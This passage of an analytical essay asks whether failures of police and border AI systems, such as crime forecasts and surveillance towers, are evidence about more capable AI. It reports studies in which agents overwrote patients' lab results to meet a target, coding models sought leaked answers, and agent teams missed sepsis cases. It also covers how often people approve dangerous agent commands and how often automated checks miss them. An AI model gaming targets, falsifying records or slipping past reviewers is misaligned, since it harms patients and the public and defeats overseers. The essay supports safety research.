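Yearly tests with published results would let a legislator judge one agency's towers. Alignment researchers have a broader question, which is whether failures in police and border systems are evidence about AI far more capable than a tower's image classifier. The argument that they are has four steps:

1. A failure occurred.
2. It had a certain cause.
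3. More capable AI shares that cause.
4. The failure is therefore evidence about such AI.

### Where the argument can break

Calling something a failure requires a standard. Plainfield's low hit rate, for example, did not by itself show that its crime forecasts were poor. A death near a surveillance tower is a failure of the system only if a working tower would have brought help in time.

Most of the cases give weaker evidence about what caused the failure. The best way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the failure goes away. Researchers have removed the feedback from simulated crime forecasts, but nobody has done this in a real police force. Outsiders also cannot tell which part of the system failed when José Morales Bernal died near a tower.

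Whether a failure would recur with more capable AI depends on its cause. If a classifier mistakes people for cattle because its training images included few groups at night, a better one may not make that mistake. But improving the classifier would not help if no agent was free to answer the alert. The failures least related to the software are therefore the most likely to recur as it improves.

Even a shared cause can have a different effect in a more capable system. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the true objective and the proxy used in training. But they may also better understand what their designers meant. Finding out which effect is larger requires experiments on those models.

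Each of these doubts lowers the chance that the argument holds. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a failure occurred, 70% sure of its cause if it did, and 50% sure that advanced AI shares that cause. With these invented figures, the chance that all three are true is 28% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). The argument therefore has a 72% chance of failing for this case, but that is no reason to think advanced AI is safe.

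### Four positions

The philosopher Travis LaCroix regards crime forecasting as misalignment that has already happened. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent. Delegation can go wrong if the agent pursues a different objective, if the principal can't verify what the agent does, or if several principals want different things. LaCroix finds all three problems in crime forecasting. Arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime, the biased records hide how little the parties know about one another, and the residents most affected have the least power to correct the model. LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people with conflicting interests.

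*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) similarly calls predictive policing a small version of a failure that future law enforcement AI could cause, because the algorithms minimise reported crime instead of actual crime. PredPol doesn't quite fit this description, because it forecasts reported crime and has no means of discouraging victims from calling the police. CompStat is a closer match, although there people gamed the measure rather than a machine. US police departments use this management system to track crime, and it influences officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, it led officers to under-record crime. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real drop was about 40%.

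That would not surprise researchers who see these as ordinary institutional failures. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examined real accidents, including the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws similar lessons from older technological disasters. It recommends senior safety posts and incentives for habitual critics, and expresses doubt that technical fixes alone can make AI safe.

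Both works call for AI safety research to pay more attention to institutions. The further claim that such failures reveal little about systems with aims of their own rests on a distinction between two dangers. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes the danger that society pursues easily measured goals at the expense of more important ones from the danger that AI systems come to seek influence. Clarke illustrates the difference with an AI police service that tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not plan a long campaign to change public opinion. A more general system might obstruct attempts to correct it. No tower or crime forecast is known to have done so, and none had the ability, so these cases are no evidence either way about whether AI systems will come to seek influence.

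Police organisations tend to see the problem as one of how agencies adopt AI. In April 2026 the National Policing Institute, a US research body, brought together leaders from 13 agencies at a meeting hosted by Microsoft. It concluded that American police lack a plan for building the staff skills, capacity and policies they need to use AI responsibly. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* proposes a national research programme to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI for writing reports. On this view, the tools are worth having, and better engineering and training can deal with most of their faults.

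The best argument for this position comes from comparing the tools with policing without them. In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked whether people would really prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to less crime, lower costs and algorithmic bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the algorithm could entrench it. Shah's question also assumes a benefit that the independent evaluations did not find. RAND detected no reduction in crime from Shreveport's forecasts and no protective effect from Chicago's first list.

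If the goal is wrong, training and engineering also can't help, and a system that served its owners better would do more harm. Human Rights Watch's findings on Xinjiang are the clearest example. Raji and Dobbe argue more generally that those who control a system can set its priorities "in knowing direct opposition to the well-being of other, less influential actors". LaCroix adds that a system can be aligned with one group and misaligned with another.

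This objection is harder to apply to border towers. Someone who opposes the deterrence policy may want fewer people detected, but Graciela Gómez Hernández, who told her family she could not go on, presumably needed someone to find her. The same tower can harm a person and save them later that day, depending on what agents do after the alert.

The four positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different steps of the argument. Critics of the goal reject the operators' standard for what counts as failure, while police organisations weigh the failures against benefits. LaCroix and those who stress institutions can agree on what went wrong in Plainfield or Chicago and still disagree about what it implies for systems that make plans. Experiments can help with that disagreement.

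### Who exploits the proxy

Alignment researchers use the term *reward misspecification* when the score a system learns to increase leaves out something its designers want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually leaves people worse off, with no limit to how much worse.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An agency divides 100 hours between detection (d) and rescue (r), and the true value of its work is ln(d) + ln(r), so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. Its managers count only detections. If they raise d from 10 hours to 50, the true value rises from 6.8 to 7.8. It then falls to 6.8 at 90 hours and 4.6 at 99, and it keeps falling without limit as r approaches zero. The detection count rises throughout, but the true value rises with it only for the first 40 added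 hours, so early success is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to push further.

Border towers match the first half of this account, since their published requirements omit rescue. But managers, not the tower's software, move hours from rescue to detection. With language-model agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on a computer, the software itself can exploit such an omission.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which following the rules meant missing a performance target. One agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. It declared the other 25 patients' lab results to be errors and overwrote them. Some police officers under CompStat similarly falsified crime records to meet targets. The share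 of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was 25% or more for most models. Newer models were not reliably safer than their predecessors.

These rates don't predict how often agents misbehave at work, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers built the conflict and some of the loopholes into the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had no recorded failures, but given the number of scenarios, its true failure rate on tasks like these could be almost 9%. Newer models have since come out.

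Some of the machines' misbehavior appears to come from how people train them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models on hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers, where the models learned that looking for them worked. If that is right, some failures of machines are also failures of institutions, because a careless training process can teach a capable model to cheat.

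*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on text versions of simple puzzles that have a visible score and a hidden safety score. Models often did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one, and further training did not correct this. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, some models scored well on safety only because they had misunderstood the environment. Border statistics can mislead auditors in a similar way, since the interdiction rate can rise because a tower has broken.

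### Learning from one's own outputs

Developers can create a feedback loop like the one in crime forecasting when they train language models on text that models wrote or on people's ratings of that text.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied the ratings used to train models in *Alignment Tampering*. Usually, a model writes several answers, people pick the better ones, and training makes such answers more common. The researchers deliberately trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Raters chose these answers for their quality, but their choices didn't record the reason. Before training on these choices, 19% of the model's answers contained the word, and afterwards nearly all did.

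The effect also appeared when the researchers simply generated several answers and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. In a simplified version, if a fifth of answers contain the word and those always win, the chance that the best of N answers contains it is:

1 − 0.8ᴺ

If each answer has a 20% chance of containing a particular word, the chance that at least one contains it is 59% with four answers and 97% with sixteen. Hahm and colleagues measured a lower figure for sixteen, 60%, partly because answers with the word were not always chosen. A police force that visits only the top-ranked boxes magnifies small differences in much the same way.

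Reweighting the records works in crime forecasting because uneven patrols cause the distortion. It would not work in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where the distortion comes from two traits that occur together, because changing how often each answer appears would not separate them. The amplification stopped when the researchers removed the link between quality and the word. They had also put the fault in their model themselves, so the experiment shows that such a fault can occur, but not how common it is.

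Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model for five rounds on professional biographies that it had written itself. In one version, its gender gap in recognising people's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 on the researchers' scale, while its score for predicting its training text kept improving. The researchers calculated that score on text the model had produced in each round, which is like testing a crime forecast against the records of the patrols it directed. The model's score on a separate test of general knowledge fell from 42% to 32%, mostly after the first round.

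In a second version, which prompted the model differently, the gap peaked at 18.8 and ended at 13.5, close to where it started, though another measure of bias still ended higher than it began. These results come from one small model, but the mixed result is consistent with what happened in Baltimore, where the direction of the drift depended on which crimes the forecast used.

People can also be part of the feedback loop. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly. Their decisions could then become training data for the next model. The problem is harder to escape with patrols than with text, because a police force discovers nothing on streets its officers never visit. Developers of language models can usually still find human writing,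 though it is getting harder to identify.

### Approving what one can't check

The soldiers who dismissed true alarms in South Korea had probably seen many false ones. Programmers who supervise AI agents are in a similar position, because nearly everything the agents ask to do is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see.

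Anthropic ran what was in effect a seeded alarm test with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people were still reading the requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

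Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But other studies describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests.

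Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved each action, while others first wrote rules for types of action, such as spending money. The rule-writers' block rate for excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly set their rules to "ask me", so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

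Border control is an imperfect comparison because a soldier with enough time and the right recording can recognise a swimmer, while a user may not be able to tell what an agent's command will do, however long they look at it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. More staff would help a control room with too many alarms, but they would not help a reviewer who can't understand the request.

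Anthropic's automated check did far better than people, which supports the view that engineering can improve oversight. But the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and someone has to find out what kinds of commands it misses. A border agency that used software to review its operators' decisions would face the same task.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, across 12 tasks, teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical specifications less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

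In the main task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

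One version used a single agent, and the other used a manager that divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

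Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice the missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to about four when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, because they did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for every label.

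Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The best remedy combined a written safety document with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. Results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap in only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, where some of the researchers work.

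As with the sepsis teams, CBP's towers can pass all their tests even though nobody reaches the people they detect. The equivalent of a safety lead would be an official responsible for everything from first sighting to rescue. But that official would need information as well as authority, and the South Korean battalion commander in 2022 never heard about the alarm at the fence. Appointing an official also wouldn't fix a shortage of staff in the control room, whereas a software team can easily add an agent.

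A separate problem arises when agents serve different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting tested, even when the agents could communicate. Something similar could happen if police, border and rescue services each bought an agent to pursue their own targets.

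### What gets into the record

Journalists and auditors look for failures, so failures become public more often than successes. If 20 of 100 systems fail, and half of the failures but only 5% of the successes become public, people will hear of 10 failures and 4 successes. They may conclude that 71% of systems fail, when only 20% do.

Secrecy can hide failures too. If the same invented example included another 100 systems, all secret, the public record would look the same whether none or 60 of them failed. Border Patrol's deleted footage and the unpublished result of the SGR-A1's trial are real gaps of this kind. The two biases have opposite effects, but nobody knows how large either one is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

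Suppliers have an incentive to report successes, while journalists have an incentive to report failures. People with stock in PredPol ran its most favourable trial, and Anthropic tested its own automated check. Laboratory experiments are also a biased sample, because researchers design many of them to provoke a failure.

The record is therefore weak evidence of how often such systems fail, but better evidence of how they can fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that operators can film a man ten times and still respond too late. Evaluations commissioned before the results were known, such as RAND's in Shreveport, are less affected by this selection and deserve more weight.

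### Language models in police and border work

Police and immigration officers have begun to use language models, and most reported uses involve writing. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposal to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match in November 2025. According to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Copilot produced a reference to disorder at an earlier match that never took place. Britain's PoliceAI centre has since advised officers to stop using generative AI to prepare court statements. According to Futurism, the centre's head, Alex Murray, said "we need to slow it down a bit".

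In Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents for using AI to draft use-of-force reports. Digital Watch's *AI use by US immigration agents sparks concern* says that one agent had given ChatGPT a short description and some images, and that body-camera footage differed from the written account. Courts rely on what the officer remembers when they use such reports to judge whether force was reasonable.

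These incidents don't show how common such errors are. The evidence of a benefit is also thin. The National Policing Institute notes that two studies with random assignment found no time savings from AI-assisted reports, although officers thought they were saving time. A department that relied on a survey of its officers would have concluded that the software saved time.

Some lessons from older systems apply here almost unchanged. An officer who signs a machine's draft is reviewing its output and faces the same temptation to accept it. The officer was there and can check the draft against memory, but a fluent draft could displace a hazy memory. Writing an account before seeing the draft would protect against that.

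The origin of each record matters even more when software writes police reports than it did for crime forecasts. Axon's Draft One writes reports from body-camera audio, and an EFF investigation on Techdirt found that it "seems deliberately designed to avoid audits". If nobody can tell which words came from the software, a court can't judge the report properly. The same reports may later become training data for forecasting and risk-scoring systems, which would then treat the software's errors as events that officers had witnessed.

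The experiments on AI agents will become directly relevant if agencies let language models act as well as write, for example by searching databases or sending patrols. None of these reports describes an agency doing that yet.

### The failures compared

The table's evidence column is about what happened in each case, and the last column is about whether the cause is likely to be present in more capable AI.

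| Type of failure and case | Place of failure | Strength of evidence | Relevance to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal: Xinjiang's police platform | Goal | Moderate: the app's code and interviews, but no access to the central system | High for misuse, because a better system would serve the same goal. None for systems with aims of their own |
| Overbroad rule: a sentry gun that treats every human in the DMZ as an enemy | Goal | Moderate for the rule; no known wrongful shooting | Moderate: a capable system could recognise exceptions, but only if its operators want it to |
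| Missing requirement: border towers and rescue | Goal and measure | Strong that published requirements omit rescue; weak that this caused particular deaths | High: agents also neglect what their targets leave out |
| Feedback: crime forecasts | Measure | Strong in theory and simulation; weak in the field | High where models learn from their own outputs, though the remedy differs |
| Unsuitable labels: the iBorderCtrl lie detector | Measure | Strong that its training lies were staged; very weak for its accuracy | Moderate: more capability doesn't supply a missing truth to learn from |
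| Change of use: Chicago's list of likely victims | Human response | Strong that police used it to look for suspects; weak that it increased arrests | High: any system's owners can reuse its output |
| Adaptation: eight Marines and a person-detector; routes in Arizona | Performance | Moderate: one small test and several correlational studies | High in kind, but the old detection rates no longer apply |
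| Shared weak point: the Gaza fence | Performance and human response | Strong that attackers disabled the equipment; disputed who was responsible | Moderate: many agents running on one model may share a fault |
| Missed alarms: three crossings in South Korea | Human response | Strong for the events; false-alarm rates unknown | High: people supervising agents also approve rare dangerous actions |
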